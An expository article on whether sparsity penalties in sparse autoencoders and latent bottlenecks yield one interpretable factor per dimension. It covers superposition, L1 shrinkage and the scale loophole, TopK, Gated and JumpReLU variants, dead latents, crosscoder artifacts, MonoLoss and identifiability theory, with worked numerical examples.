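# Sparsity Penalties on Latent Bottlenecks: Can They Give One Interpretable Factor per Dimension?

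## Latent codes, bottlenecks and the aim of one factor per dimension

A sparsity penalty is a term added to a neural network's training loss that grows with the activity in an internal vector. Researchers add it hoping that each entry of the vector will represent one understandable property of the data, and that changing the entry will change one thing about the network's behavior. The idea is decades old in neuroscience and signal processing. Since 2023 it has also been one of the main ways to study the internals of language models, though researchers still disagree about how well it works.

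A neural network computes in layers, each of which takes in a list of numbers, combines them using learned weights, and passes on a new list. The numbers in these lists are called activations. The entries of a list are also called its dimensions, because a list of n numbers marks a point in n-dimensional space. A bottleneck is a layer that all or most of the information must pass through and that either has few entries or limits how many can be active at once. The list, or vector, that a bottleneck produces for one input is called a code, and each entry in the code is a latent.

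Suppose a text model compresses a customer's letter into a code and then reconstructs the letter from it. Letters differ in language (French or English), politeness and topic (a refund or something else). Each of these is a factor, meaning a property that can vary by itself. In the ideal code, the first latent is active for French, the second for politeness and the third for refunds, so a polite French letter about a refund has the code (1, 1, 1) and a rude English letter about a late parcel has (0, 0, 0). Such a code is easy to read. Increasing the second latent would make the letter politer, ideally without changing its language or topic. A latent is monosemantic if it responds to a single factor and polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated ones.

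### Why ordinary dimensions may mix factors

Nothing in ordinary training aligns factors with dimensions. Suppose a layer has two dimensions and represents two factors, language and politeness. It could hold language in one dimension and politeness in the other, or it could equally hold 0.71 × (language + politeness) in the first and 0.71 × (language − politeness) in the second, which is the same arrangement rotated by 45 degrees. In the rotated version, both dimensions respond to both factors, but the layer has lost no information because a later layer can reverse the rotation. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, use this rotation to show that polysemantic responses can result solely from the coordinate system.

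Whether individual dimensions are worth interpreting depends on the layer. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point out that one can apply any invertible linear map to a set of word vectors, undo it in the weights that follow, and get an identical model with entirely different dimensions. Other layers apply a nonlinear function to each dimension separately, which makes the individual dimensions matter, and Elhage and colleagues use the word "neuron" only for these dimensions. Even in these layers, factors often don't match individual dimensions. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

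The best-known explanation for such neurons is superposition, in which a model stores more factors than it has dimensions by using overlapping directions. Only two directions can be at right angles in a plane, but the letter model could still fit its three factors there by placing them 120 degrees apart, a geometry that Shi and colleagues work through. To read off a factor, a later layer measures how far the activation vector points along that factor's direction. If a letter is French and has neither of the other properties, the reading is 1 for language and −½ for both politeness and topic. A ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, then removes the two false readings, and the recovery is exact. If the letter is French and polite, the reading for each of those two factors is only ½. If it has all three properties, the directions cancel, leaving the same zero vector as a letter with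 none of them. Superposition therefore works best when factors are sparse and seldom occur together.

Elhage and colleagues showed that training can find such arrangements. They trained small networks to compress synthetic factors into a narrower layer and reconstruct them, in one case compressing 20 factors into five dimensions. When the factors were active nearly all the time, the network kept the five most important and dropped the others. As the factors became rarer, it stored more than five, at first in pairs pointing in opposite directions.

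That result comes from toy networks with invented data. For large language models, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, still class superposition as a hypothesis, since polysemantic neurons can have other causes. Bricken and colleagues give an example of one such cause. Suppose a single neuron is either on or off, and there are four equally common contexts, each followed by its own next word. If the neuron fires for one context only, the network predicts that word with certainty and guesses among three words the rest of the time, for an average loss (the error that training reduces) of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for two of the contexts, the network always guesses between two words, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron that responds to two contexts, even though no directions overlap. Some researchers now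 doubt the original evidence for superposition as well. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, attributes the polysemantic neurons of an early image model to ordinary architectural faults. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the running vector that a language model's layers share, but not in its neurons.

### The sparse autoencoder

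If factors do lie along directions that no single dimension matches, one can try to learn the directions. An autoencoder is a network that rebuilds its own input after passing it through a code. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does this with a code in which few latents are active for any one input. In the work on language models the input, x, is itself a vector of activations copied from some layer of the model. The encoder turns it into a code:

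z = ReLU(Wx + b)

The decoder turns the code back into an approximation of the input:

x̂ = Dz + c

Training adjusts W, b, D and c so as to make the following quantity small on average over a great many inputs:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

Here x has n entries and z has m latents, z₁ to zₘ. Each row of the weight matrix W gives the direction along which the encoder measures x to set one latent. The vector b holds one offset per latent; a negative offset keeps the latent at zero until x matches its direction strongly enough. The columns of D form the dictionary, which contains one direction per latent. The decoder rebuilds the activation from these directions and always adds the constant c. The first term of the loss is the squared reconstruction error. In the second term, the experimenter chooses a positive number λ to set how strongly the loss penalizes latent activity. This term is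 called an L1 penalty because a ReLU never returns a negative number, so the sum of the latents equals the sum of their absolute values.

The letters show why the penalty might undo a rotation. Suppose an unmixed dictionary has one direction for French and another for politeness, and a mixed dictionary has the same directions turned by 45 degrees. Both reconstruct the activations perfectly. For a rude French letter, the penalty is λ with the unmixed dictionary and 1.41λ with the mixed one, which represents the letter with two latents at 0.71 each. For a polite French letter, the penalties are 2λ and 1.41λ. Which dictionary has the lower overall penalty therefore depends on how often the factors occur separately.

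An SAE could halve its penalty without becoming any sparser by halving all its latents and doubling the length of its dictionary directions, which leaves the reconstruction unchanged. Barez and colleagues explain that researchers usually prevent this by fixing every direction at length one. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) used one matrix for both the encoder and decoder, so that the same direction detects and reconstructs a factor, whereas Bricken and colleagues learned the two separately.

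### Wide codes and narrow codes

A classical autoencoder has a narrow bottleneck, with far fewer latents than input dimensions. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, compare its code to a principal component analysis, the standard statistical method for summarising data in a few directions. An SAE usually has more latents than its input has dimensions, but it restricts how many are in use at one time. Peng and colleagues reason that a body of text may span a vast number of concepts while a single sentence contains only a few. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on a layer of 512 neurons, concentrating on one with 4,096 latents.

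The encoder turns 512 numbers into 4,096, and in general infinitely many codes would reconstruct the same activation equally well. Only the sparsity requirement can narrow the choice. Nobody knows a fast general method for finding the sparsest code exactly, so an SAE approximates it with one matrix multiplication and a ReLU. Bricken and colleagues saw an advantage in this crude method because a more powerful one might find factors that the language model, itself built from similar simple layers, cannot access.

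Width also changes what "one factor per dimension" can mean. With three latents for three factors, each latent would ideally represent one factor, and no two latents would share a factor. In a wide code, each latent may respond to a single thing while that thing is spread across many latents. Cunningham and colleagues found a latent that fired only on apostrophes, but not on all of them; other latents fired on the apostrophes in words like "we'll" and "don't". A wide code for the letters might likewise have no latent for French in general, but one for French greetings, another for French complaints and so on. Each could be clear to a reader, but none would be the language switch that the ideal three-latent code contains.

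### From the visual cortex to language models

Barez and colleagues trace the idea of sparse, interpretable codes to proposals by Horace Barlow in 1961 and David Field in 1994 that brains represent information this way. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and Field broke natural images down into sparse combinations of learned patterns, which resembled the responses of cells in the primary visual cortex. Meanwhile, signal-processing engineers were working on a similar problem, how to write a signal as the sum of a few items from an oversized dictionary. Most of these methods search for a new code for every input, which is too slow for the amount of data a language model produces. An SAE learns an encoder once and then predicts each code in a single step.

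*Representation Learning* (Bengio, Courville and Vincent, 2012) listed sparsity among ten broad assumptions about the world that could help a network separate the factors behind its data. Sparsity here means that only a small fraction of the possible factors matter for any one observation. The paper presented it as useful alongside other assumptions, such as smoothness and the slow change of many factors over time, but not as sufficient by itself. Early sparse autoencoders worked directly on images. Peng and colleagues cite one from 2011 with an L1 penalty and one from 2014 that kept only the largest few latents and zeroed the rest, a rule called TopK. Both produced latents for recognisable things such as edges.

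*Toy Models of Superposition* gave dictionary learning a new purpose. If language models pack factors into overlapping directions, dictionary learning should be able to separate them, and in 2023 two groups reported that it could. Cunningham and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia models, a family of small open language models. To score a latent, they had a language model describe the texts that activated it, used the description to predict its activity on other texts, and measured the correlation between predicted and actual activity. The latents scored higher on average than the model's own dimensions, random directions and the directions found by older statistical methods, but their lead shrank in later layers and almost vanished in the last. The scores were also modest, with the first five latents of one dictionary ranging from −0.11, for "actions performed by a subject or object", to 0.57.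 Bricken and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, trained SAEs on 8 billion activation samples from a one-layer language model and argued that the typical latent was interpretable.

### Where the penalty sits

Both groups used a post-hoc SAE, one trained on the activations of a finished model. The model is unchanged and doesn't use the code in its own computation. To intervene on the model through a latent, an experimenter has to edit the activations, either by replacing them with the SAE's altered reconstruction or by adding the latent's direction. A reconstruction never exactly matches the original activations.

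A built-in bottleneck trains together with the model, whose later layers compute from the sparse code, so changing a latent directly changes the model's computation. Bricken and colleagues tried to get interpretable neurons in roughly this way before they turned to SAEs, even allowing only one active neuron at a time. Superposition disappeared, but the neurons were still polysemantic, for the reason the four-context example illustrates. They concluded that the next-word objective caused the problem, and that an SAE can avoid it because it minimises squared error instead. If they are right, the same sparsity constraint can have different effects in a built-in bottleneck and in an SAE.

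The penalty can also act on the latent code of a generative model, which produces text or images from a code, as the letter model does. Bengio and colleagues describe the probabilistic version, in which the designer assumes in advance that each latent is most likely to be near zero. The same penalty would also work in a world model, which predicts how an environment will change, or a policy, which chooses actions. The factors worth encoding would differ in each case. For example, the pattern on the wallpaper matters for reconstructing a picture of a room but may be useless for deciding where to walk.

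### Meaning and control

"One factor per dimension" means both that each latent responds to a single factor and that changing the latent changes a single behaviour. Bricken and colleagues treat these as separate requirements of a good dictionary. They ask that we can interpret both when a latent is active and how it affects later layers, and that the two interpretations agree.

The SAE's loss doesn't guarantee that agreement, because it compares x with x̂ and adds up the latents but doesn't include the language model's output. A latent could track politeness in letters perfectly while the model's tone depends on something else, so that turning the latent up has no effect. Or the latent's direction could include a little of the refund topic, so that turning it up makes letters politer but also makes them mention money.

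Researchers can study what a latent means by checking which texts activate it, whether a description of it predicts its activity on new texts, and, if they built the data, whether it matches a known factor. Showing that the latent controls behaviour requires them to raise, lower or delete it and measure both the intended change in behaviour and any other changes.

Sometimes the two kinds of evidence agree. When Cunningham and colleagues removed the apostrophe latent's contribution, the prediction that fell most was "s", which usually follows an apostrophe in words like "let's". The evidence from ordinary neurons is less tidy. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment in which Wes Gurnee and others found single neurons that detect French text in models of different sizes. Switching off one such neuron raised the loss by 8% in a model with 70 million parameters and by 0.2% in a model with 6.9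 billion.

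## How a sparsity penalty changes a latent code

An L1 penalty sets weak latents to exactly zero and lowers all the others. A calculation with a single latent shows why. Suppose the input is one number, x, the latent z can't be negative, and the decoder copies z straight to the output. Training then minimises

½(x − z)² + λz

where the half only tidies the algebra. The slope of this loss with respect to z is z − x + λ, which is zero at z = x − λ. If x is less than λ, that point is negative and out of bounds, so the lowest available loss is at z = 0. The best latent is therefore

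z = max(0, x − λ)

Statisticians call this rule soft thresholding. With λ = 0.5, an input of 3 becomes 2.5 and an input of 0.4 becomes 0.

The exact zeros come from the penalty's constant slope. Raising z slightly above zero reduces the error at a rate of x and increases the penalty at a rate of λ, so a latent whose input is below λ stays at zero. A penalty on the squared latent, ½λz², is almost flat near zero, and the best latent under it is x/(1 + λ). This shrinks every latent without setting any to zero. With the same λ, 0.4 becomes 0.27 and 3 becomes 2.

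The penalty also shrinks the latents that stay active, which is an unwanted side effect. Subtracting λ from a latent that is already above the threshold doesn't make the code sparser, and it makes the reconstruction worse. It also distorts proportions. When λ is 0.5, inputs of 3 and 0.6 become latents of 2.5 and 0.1, so a fivefold ratio becomes 25-fold, and anyone reading the code would underrate the weaker factor.

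Full-sized SAEs show the same effect. In *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues found that SAEs with an L1 penalty produced reconstructions that were systematically too short, and that this bias grew with λ. In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) tested for shrinkage by freezing a trained decoder and the choice of active latents, then searching for the latent values that best reconstructed the input. For SAEs trained with L1, these values were mostly higher than the encoder's. Using them closed only part of the gap to SAEs trained without L1. This is consistent with a warning from Rajamanoharan and colleagues that the penalty can also lead to worse dictionary directions, which rescaling the latents cannot repair.

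### The scale loophole

An SAE can lower its L1 penalty by shrinking its latents and lengthening its dictionary directions to match. Doing this by a factor of c divides the penalty by c and leaves the output unchanged, because (cD)(z/c) = Dz. In the one-latent example, a decoder that multiplies by c changes the loss to ½(x − cz)² + λz, and the best output becomes max(0, x − λ/c). As c grows, both the shrinkage and the sparsity therefore disappear. With c = 10, the threshold falls from 0.5 to 0.05, and an input of 0.4 comes out as 0.35 instead of 0.

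Besides holding every decoder direction at length one, researchers can close the loophole by weighting each latent by the length of its decoder direction, so that the penalty becomes

λ(z₁‖d₁‖ + z₂‖d₂‖ + … + zₘ‖dₘ‖)

where dᵢ is the direction for latent i. Dividing zᵢ by c and multiplying dᵢ by c now changes nothing. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used this version to train SAEs with up to 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model from Anthropic. Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?*, describe a further option, an added penalty on the squared decoder weights. It makes unlimited growth expensive, but it gives the experimenter a second coefficient to tune.

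Adding an L1 term to a bottleneck inside a larger network can easily leave the loophole open. Such a network has no separate dictionary whose directions one would think to fix, and the layer after the bottleneck can learn weights c times larger. Lu and colleagues point out that adding nonlinear layers to the decoder doesn't generally remove the ambiguity unless something restricts the weights. If the next layer first normalises its input to a standard size, as many layers in language models do, the normalisation cancels c without any change in the weights. The penalty in the training log can then fall a long way while just as many latents stay active.

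A falling L1 term is therefore poor evidence of a sparse code. Counting active latents is better, though the count can depend on a cutoff. When Lu and colleagues trained an L1 autoencoder on handwritten digits, the sizes of the latents ranged from large to very small, with no clear gap between active and inactive ones.

### Penalising the number of active latents

Ideally the penalty would depend only on how many latents are active. In the one-latent example, suppose the penalty is λ for any nonzero latent, regardless of its size. The total loss is then λ if z = x and ½x² if z = 0. The latent should therefore keep its full value if x is above √(2λ), which is 1 when λ = 0.5, and be zero otherwise. An input of 3 stays at 3, and an input of 0.4 becomes 0. Rescaling the decoder doesn't lower the penalty because it doesn't change the number of active latents. But this penalty is hard to train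 with, because a network learns from gradients and a small change in its weights almost never changes that number.

TopK drops the penalty and fixes the number of active latents, known as L0, at k. With k = 2, the values 3, 1.2, 0.8 and 0.4 become 3, 1.2, 0 and 0. Training minimises only the reconstruction error, which removes both shrinkage and the scale loophole. The experimenter also sets L0 directly instead of searching for a λ that produces it. Gao and colleagues, at OpenAI, found that TopK reconstructed activations better than ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty at the same L0, and that the difference grew with the number of latents.

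TopK still requires someone to choose k, and experiments with known factors show that a badly chosen sparsity level can damage the latents. TopK also assigns the same number of latents to every input, so a one-line letter gets as many as a long complaint about three different orders. Gao and colleagues considered this probably suboptimal. A variant called BatchTopK instead keeps the n × k largest values across a batch of n inputs, so some inputs can use more latents than others.

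A Gated SAE keeps the L1 penalty but applies it only to the decision about which latents are active. Its encoder computes two numbers for each latent, a gate and a magnitude. The latent equals the magnitude if the gate is positive and zero otherwise. The penalty applies to the positive part of the gate, so it doesn't push the magnitude down. The on/off step has no useful gradient, so a second reconstruction loss trains the gates by penalizing the error when a copy of the decoder rebuilds the input from the gate values.

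This second loss adds 50% to the computation in each training step, so Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared Gated SAEs with L1 SAEs that had 50% more latents. On three language models with up to 7 billion parameters, the Gated SAEs almost eliminated shrinkage in typical settings and needed about half as many active latents for a comparable reconstruction. The gates still carry an L1 penalty, which training could lower by scaling the gate values down and the decoder directions up, so the decoder directions still need a fixed length or an equivalent weighting.

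JumpReLU comes closest to the ideal rule. It gives each latent a learned threshold θ, sets values below θ to zero, and leaves higher values unchanged. An ordinary ReLU encoder can remove weak false signals only by subtracting from every value, which also shrinks the true signals. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) trained the thresholds with a penalty of λ times L0. A small change in θ doesn't affect the loss for most inputs, but it changes the average loss because a few inputs give the latent a value very close to θ. Training estimates the slope of this average from inputs whose values fall within a narrow window around θ. It raises θ if switching off the latent for these inputs would add less than λ to the reconstruction error on average.

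JumpReLU SAEs with about 131,000 latents reconstructed activations from Gemma 2 9B, a Google language model, at least as well as TopK SAEs and better than Gated SAEs at the same L0. JumpReLU removes shrinkage and the scale loophole and lets the number of active latents vary from input to input, but the experimenter has to choose the width of the window and the starting thresholds. Both JumpReLU and TopK also produced some latents active on more than 10% of tokens, the word pieces a language model reads. These latents tended to be harder to interpret, though they made up less than 0.06% of the dictionary.

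Better reconstruction has not brought a comparable gain in interpretability. In the Gated study, members of the research team and their colleagues rated 342 latents from Gated and L1 SAEs, mostly without knowing which was which. The Gated latents scored 0.13 higher on a scale from 0 to 2, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.06). In the JumpReLU study, five people rated 405 latents and found the Gated, TopK and JumpReLU ones about equally interpretable. Gao and colleagues did find one advantage for TopK. Their descriptions of latents as simple text patterns caught over 1.5 times as much of the activity of TopK latents as of ReLU latents, with slightly more false alarms.

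### Sparsity through noise

For each input, the encoder of a variational autoencoder (VAE) outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for every latent, and the decoder receives a code drawn at random from the resulting distribution. The loss also penalizes this distribution for departing from the prior, a distribution the designer chose in advance. A designer can pick a prior with a sharp peak at zero, such as one with density proportional to exp(−λ|z|). The negative logarithm of that density is λ|z| plus a constant, so when one looks for the single most probable code, this prior is equivalent to the L1 penalty and shrinks the latents in the same way.

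Most VAEs instead use a standard normal prior and become sparse in a different way. If the decoder doesn't use a latent, the encoder can set μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every input. This matches the prior exactly, so the penalty on that latent is zero and the latent carries only noise. Shrinking the latents and having the decoder scale them back up no longer avoids the penalty, because the penalty includes the term −log σ, which grows without limit as the whole distribution shrinks towards zero.

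The drawback, Lu and colleagues explain, is that the decoder has to ignore the noise, most easily by setting its weights from that latent to zero, which disables the latent for every input. An ordinary VAE can discard latents it never needs, but it has trouble using one latent only for French letters and another only for refunds, which is the kind of sparsity an SAE provides.

The hybrid model VAEase multiplies each random draw by 1 − σ before passing it to the decoder. A latent that is pure noise for one input has σ near 1, so it reaches the decoder as approximately zero. For another input, the same latent may have σ near 0 and pass through almost unchanged. VAEase has no λ to tune and adds no parameters to a VAE.

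Lu and colleagues tested it on synthetic data with several groups of points, each needing a known number of dimensions. The groups were three flat subspaces in one dataset and four curved surfaces in the other. The table gives the number of latents each method used per group.

| Method | Flat groups (true values 4, 4, 4) | Curved groups (true values 5, 5, 10, 10) |
|---|---|---|
| VAEase | 5, 4, 4 | 5, 5, 11, 11 |
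| Ordinary VAE | 13, 13, 13 | 17, 21, 20, 19 |
| SAE with TopK | 10, 10, 7 | 10, 12, 18, 19 |
| SAE with L1 | 10, 11, 8 | 20, 26, 39, 29 |

TopK used up to ten latents for a four-dimensional group even though k was 4, because it used different sets of four for different points in the group. On activations from a Pythia language model, VAEase used an average of 22.5 active latents and had a reconstruction error of 39.5. TopK used 30 latents with an error of 45.1, and L1 used an average of 38.2 with an error of 46.2.

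Lu and colleagues also proved that the best possible VAEase solution uses the correct number of latents for each group, under certain assumptions about the data and as decoder noise approaches zero. This result concerns only the number of latents, so four latents that each mix four factors satisfy it as well as four latents that separate them. The study did not examine interpretability, so it remains unknown whether the sparser codes are easier to interpret.

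### Dead latents

All these methods can produce dead latents, which stay at zero for every input or, in practice, for every token in a sample of several million. A ReLU is flat below zero, so a latent that is always zero gets no training signal through its encoder weights and can't recover by itself. Under TopK, a latent can also die if its values before selection are positive but never among the k largest. The share of dead latents often grows with the size of the dictionary. Templeton and colleagues found that about 2% of latents were dead in an SAE with 1 million latents, 35% in one with 4 million and 65% in one with 34 million.

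Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, traced many of these deaths to the starting conditions. Suppose one dimension of the activations is always about 1,000, while the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 1. If a latent's starting weight on the large dimension is +0.01, that dimension adds about 10 to the latent's input every time, and the latent fires on everything. If the weight is −0.01, it subtracts about 10 and the latent never fires, so the rest of the activations hardly matter in either case.

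To measure the problem, Simon and colleagues divide the size of the average activation by the size of the variation around it, and call the ratio γ. They derive that the share of latents that a ReLU leaves dead at the start is about

Φ(−4.26/γ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and 4.26 is the value for a test on 100,000 inputs. At γ = 1 the share is practically zero. At γ = 15, roughly the value for the protein-structure model AlphaFold3, it is about 39%, and it approaches 50% as γ rises further. TopK makes the problem worse, because the same k latents can win every time. With k = 64 and 8,192 latents, up to 99.2% can be dead at the start. Across 454 combinations of model and layer, γ predicted the ranking of actual starting death rates well, with correlations of 0.82 for deaths by ReLU and 0.89 for deaths by TopK.

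Some remedies give dead latents a training signal. Resampling periodically resets them towards inputs that the SAE reconstructs badly. An auxiliary loss called AuxK trains them to reconstruct what the live latents missed. Gao and colleagues combined AuxK with an encoder that starts as the transpose of the decoder, so that each latent initially detects the direction it writes. Without such measures, up to 90% of latents died, but only 7% were dead in their largest SAE, which had 16 million latents and was trained on GPT-4 activations. In *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), a study of medical search, an auxiliary loss of this kind cut the average number of dead latents from 2,713 to 38 out of 9,216.

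Even with AuxK, at least 75% of latents stayed dead in the worst models that Simon and colleagues tried. Subtracting the average activation before encoding worked much better, because it removes the constant offset that causes the deaths. This step alone reduced the share of latents that were dead at the start of training from 98% to under 5% on AlphaFold3, and from 83% to nearly zero on the protein model ESM3. A very low L0 can also increase the number of dead latents. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a test suite built on synthetic data, reports this for BatchTopK SAEs at an L0 of 15, even with an auxiliary loss, although many of these latents still fired occasionally.

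Dead latents make one factor per dimension harder to achieve, because the remaining latents each have to represent more factors. On ESM3, an SAE trained on centred activations recovered more biological concepts than an SAE with four times as many latents trained on uncentred activations. Losing a latent matters more in a narrow bottleneck than in a wide SAE. If one of the letter model's three latents dies, the other two must represent all three factors, or the model has to drop a factor.

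### A false difference between two models

The errors that L1 introduces can also change what a researcher concludes about a model. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) reports a case in crosscoders, which are sparse autoencoders trained on two models at once. The two models were a base model, trained only to predict text, and a chat model that developers made by training the base model further. Each latent has a single activity value but two decoder directions, one for each model. If the direction for the base model has length zero, the latent seems to represent something the model acquired during chat training.

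The L1 penalty on such a latent is its activity multiplied by the sum of the two lengths, and this can produce a false "chat-only" latent in two ways. If the base model represents a concept more weakly than the chat model does, the penalty can force the base direction to zero, much as soft thresholding turns 0.4 into 0. The crosscoder can also split a shared concept into one latent for each model. If the concept has activity f and directions of lengths a and b, the penalty is f(a + b) for a single shared latent and fa + fb for two separate ones, which is the same. L1 therefore doesn't favor the shared latent. TopK does, because it limits the number of active latents, and the split version uses two where the shared version uses one.

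Minder and colleagues tested for both errors by measuring how much each supposedly chat-only latent could explain in the base model, both in the activations that the crosscoder reconstructed and in the part it missed. They trained one crosscoder with L1 and another with BatchTopK on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, both with an L0 of about 100. Most of the L1 crosscoder's 3,176 supposedly chat-only latents were not specific to the chat model, whereas most of the BatchTopK crosscoder's were. Models from the Llama 3 family gave similar results.

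Minder and colleagues then added selected latents to the base model's activations, ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured how far the predictions remained from the chat model's own. For each crosscoder, they ranked the 3,176 most chat-specific latents by the difference in direction length and compared the top half with the bottom half. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, the top half closed 50% of the gap over the first nine tokens of a reply, compared with 6% for the bottom half. In the L1 crosscoder, the bottom half did slightly better than the top half, so the difference in length did not show which latents mattered.

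Yet when the experimenters used all the latents together, both crosscoders closed 78% of the gap over those tokens. The L1 crosscoder captured as much of the chat model's behaviour as the BatchTopK crosscoder but attributed parts of it to the wrong latents. Measuring only the total effect on behaviour would not have revealed this problem. The experiments covered only small models, and even the BatchTopK crosscoder left much of the chat behaviour in its reconstruction error.

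### Training for a single meaning

Sparsity does not guarantee that each latent has a single meaning, although that is the aim of using it in all the methods so far. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely wide autoencoder with k = 1 could reconstruct everything perfectly by covering the space of activations densely with latents, but its code would reveal no structure despite being as sparse as possible. They also found that in random samples of the texts that activated their GPT-4 latents, many did not yet fit a single meaning well.

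Nasiri-Sarvi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *MonoLoss*, therefore added a term to the loss that rewards single meanings directly. They worked with images and started from an existing measure called MonoScore, which tests whether the images that activate a latent resemble one another. A separate, frozen image model supplies a similarity sₙₘ for every pair of images n and m. If aₙ is the latent's activity on image n, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the score is

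(sum of aₙaₘsₙₘ over all pairs) / (sum of aₙaₘ over all pairs)

Suppose two photographs of polar bears have a similarity of 0.9, and a photograph of a football match has a similarity of 0.1 to each of them. A latent that is fully active on only the bear photographs scores 0.9, while one that is fully active on all three scores (0.9 + 0.1 + 0.1)/3, or about 0.37.

Comparing every pair of images takes too long to repeat throughout training, so Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues use an identity instead. If hₙ is the image model's vector for image n, scaled to length one, the score's numerator equals ½(‖Σaₙhₙ‖² − Σaₙ²), which can be computed in one pass through the images. For 65,536 images, this cut the time from about 25 minutes to 1.2 seconds. MonoLoss, defined as 1 minus the average score of the active latents in a batch, is multiplied by a coefficient and added to the usual loss. It lengthened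 training by about 4%.

The experiments combined three image models with four kinds of SAE, each with 8,192 latents. For BatchTopK on CLIP, the average MonoScore rose from 0.361 to 0.514, while the variance that the SAE explained fell by less than one percentage point. Because training had optimised MonoScore, a rise in class purity is stronger evidence. Class purity is the share of the images activating a latent that belong to their most common ImageNet class. It rose in all 12 combinations of model and SAE. The largest rise was from 0.152 to 0.723, for BatchTopK on a model trained with labels. For BatchTopK on SigLIP2, it rose only from 0.233 to 0.326.

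The ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty did worst. Their purity never exceeded 0.077, even with MonoLoss, and they lost the most reconstruction quality. They all used the same small penalty coefficient, 0.0001, so the result is weak evidence of what a well-tuned L1 penalty would achieve.

MonoLoss also has a proxy problem, because it treats responding to similar images as having one meaning. A latent for the colour red would respond to fire engines, tomatoes and sunsets, so it would score badly on both MonoScore and class purity despite representing a single factor. In the letter example, a latent for politeness would have the same problem, since polite letters can be about anything. Training on such a score may therefore favour narrow latents for kinds of object over general ones for properties. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues report one comparison consistent with this. When they used MonoLoss while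 fine-tuning image classifiers, the tenth-ranked unit responded to 73 images, compared with 2,837 without it. They acknowledge that the score depends on the quality of the image model that supplies the similarities. They also tested only which images activate a latent, not whether changing a purer latent would change one behaviour.

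## Theory: when the sparsest code is the true one

As the rotated letter code showed, a code can reconstruct its input perfectly and still have the wrong axes. A linear decoder can undo any rotation, so the reconstruction error can't show which axes match the factors. A sparsity penalty might show this, because rotating a code changes the sum of its absolute values.

### An impossibility result

With nonlinear decoders the ambiguity is much larger. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proved that no method can reliably learn one factor per latent from unlabelled data without assumptions about both the model and the data. For any vector z of two or more independent factors, each with a probability density, there are infinitely many invertible functions f that make every entry of f(z) depend on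 every entry of z, yet leave the joint distribution unchanged.

One can build such a function f by transforming each factor into a standard normal variable, rotating the result, and transforming each coordinate back. Independent standard normal variables have the same joint distribution after any rotation, so the scrambled factors have the same distribution as the originals. A decoder that first undoes f produces the same data from the scrambled code as the original decoder does from the true one, so nobody can distinguish the two codes using only the data.

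A sparsity penalty on the code doesn't help here. Because z and f(z) have the same distribution, the average L1 penalty is the same for both, as is the average of any other penalty that depends only on the code. Even a prior with a sharp peak at zero leaves the factors undetermined if the decoder is flexible enough to undo f.

However, the theorem doesn't cover factors that are exactly zero for a sizeable share of inputs, because their distributions have no density. It also allows any decoder, whereas an SAE's decoder is linear and can't undo a nonlinear scrambling of the factors. In a deep network, the layers after a sparse bottleneck are nonlinear, so they could undo it. Finally, the theorem assumes that the learner gets only single inputs, without labels, pairs or a time order. Locatello and colleagues accept that real data may have structure that a suitable method could exploit.

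They also trained more than 12,000 VAEs on seven image datasets, using six methods meant to separate factors. Random seed and training settings mattered more than the choice of method, and good models seemed impossible to identify without labels. None of the six methods used a sparsity penalty, so these experiments are only indirect evidence about sparse codes.

### Two factors and two latents

A linear decoder still leaves open which rotation is right. To see when an L1 penalty settles it correctly, take two factors from the letter model, language and politeness. Suppose that their directions are perpendicular, that each has size 1 when active, and that each is active with probability p, independently of the other. If each latent represents one factor, the average L1 cost per letter, leaving out λ, is

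2p

On the axes rotated by 45 degrees, a letter with one factor uses both latents, at 0.707 each. A letter with both factors uses only the first latent, at 1.414, because the factors cancel in the second. The rotated code therefore costs 1.414 whenever at least one factor is active, and its average cost is

1.414 × (2p − p²)

The true axes have a lower penalty than the rotated axes only if p is below 2 − √2, or about 0.586. At p = 0.1, the penalty is 0.2 for the true axes and 0.27 for the rotated ones. At p = 0.8, it is 1.6 for the true axes and 1.36 for the rotated ones, so minimising the penalty mixes the two factors. The calculation allows negative latents. A ReLU code would need an extra latent for the negative values, but the total penalty would be the same.

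No angle between 0 and 45 degrees gives a lower penalty than the better of these two. But a small turn away from either angle raises the penalty, so training that starts near the rotated axes can get stuck there even at p = 0.1.

If the factors are not independent, the result depends on how often they occur together. Let q be the probability that both are active. The penalty for the rotated code is then 1.414 × (2p − q), and the true axes have a lower penalty only if q/p is below 0.586, meaning that when one factor is active, the other is active less than 58.6% of the time. Suppose that 10% of letters are French and 10% are polite, but 80% of the French letters are polite. Then q is 0.08, and the penalty is 0.2 for the true axes but only 0.17 for the rotated ones, so it is lower for the code that mixes the factors even though both are rare. If the factors never occurred together, the penalty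 for the rotated axes would be 0.28.

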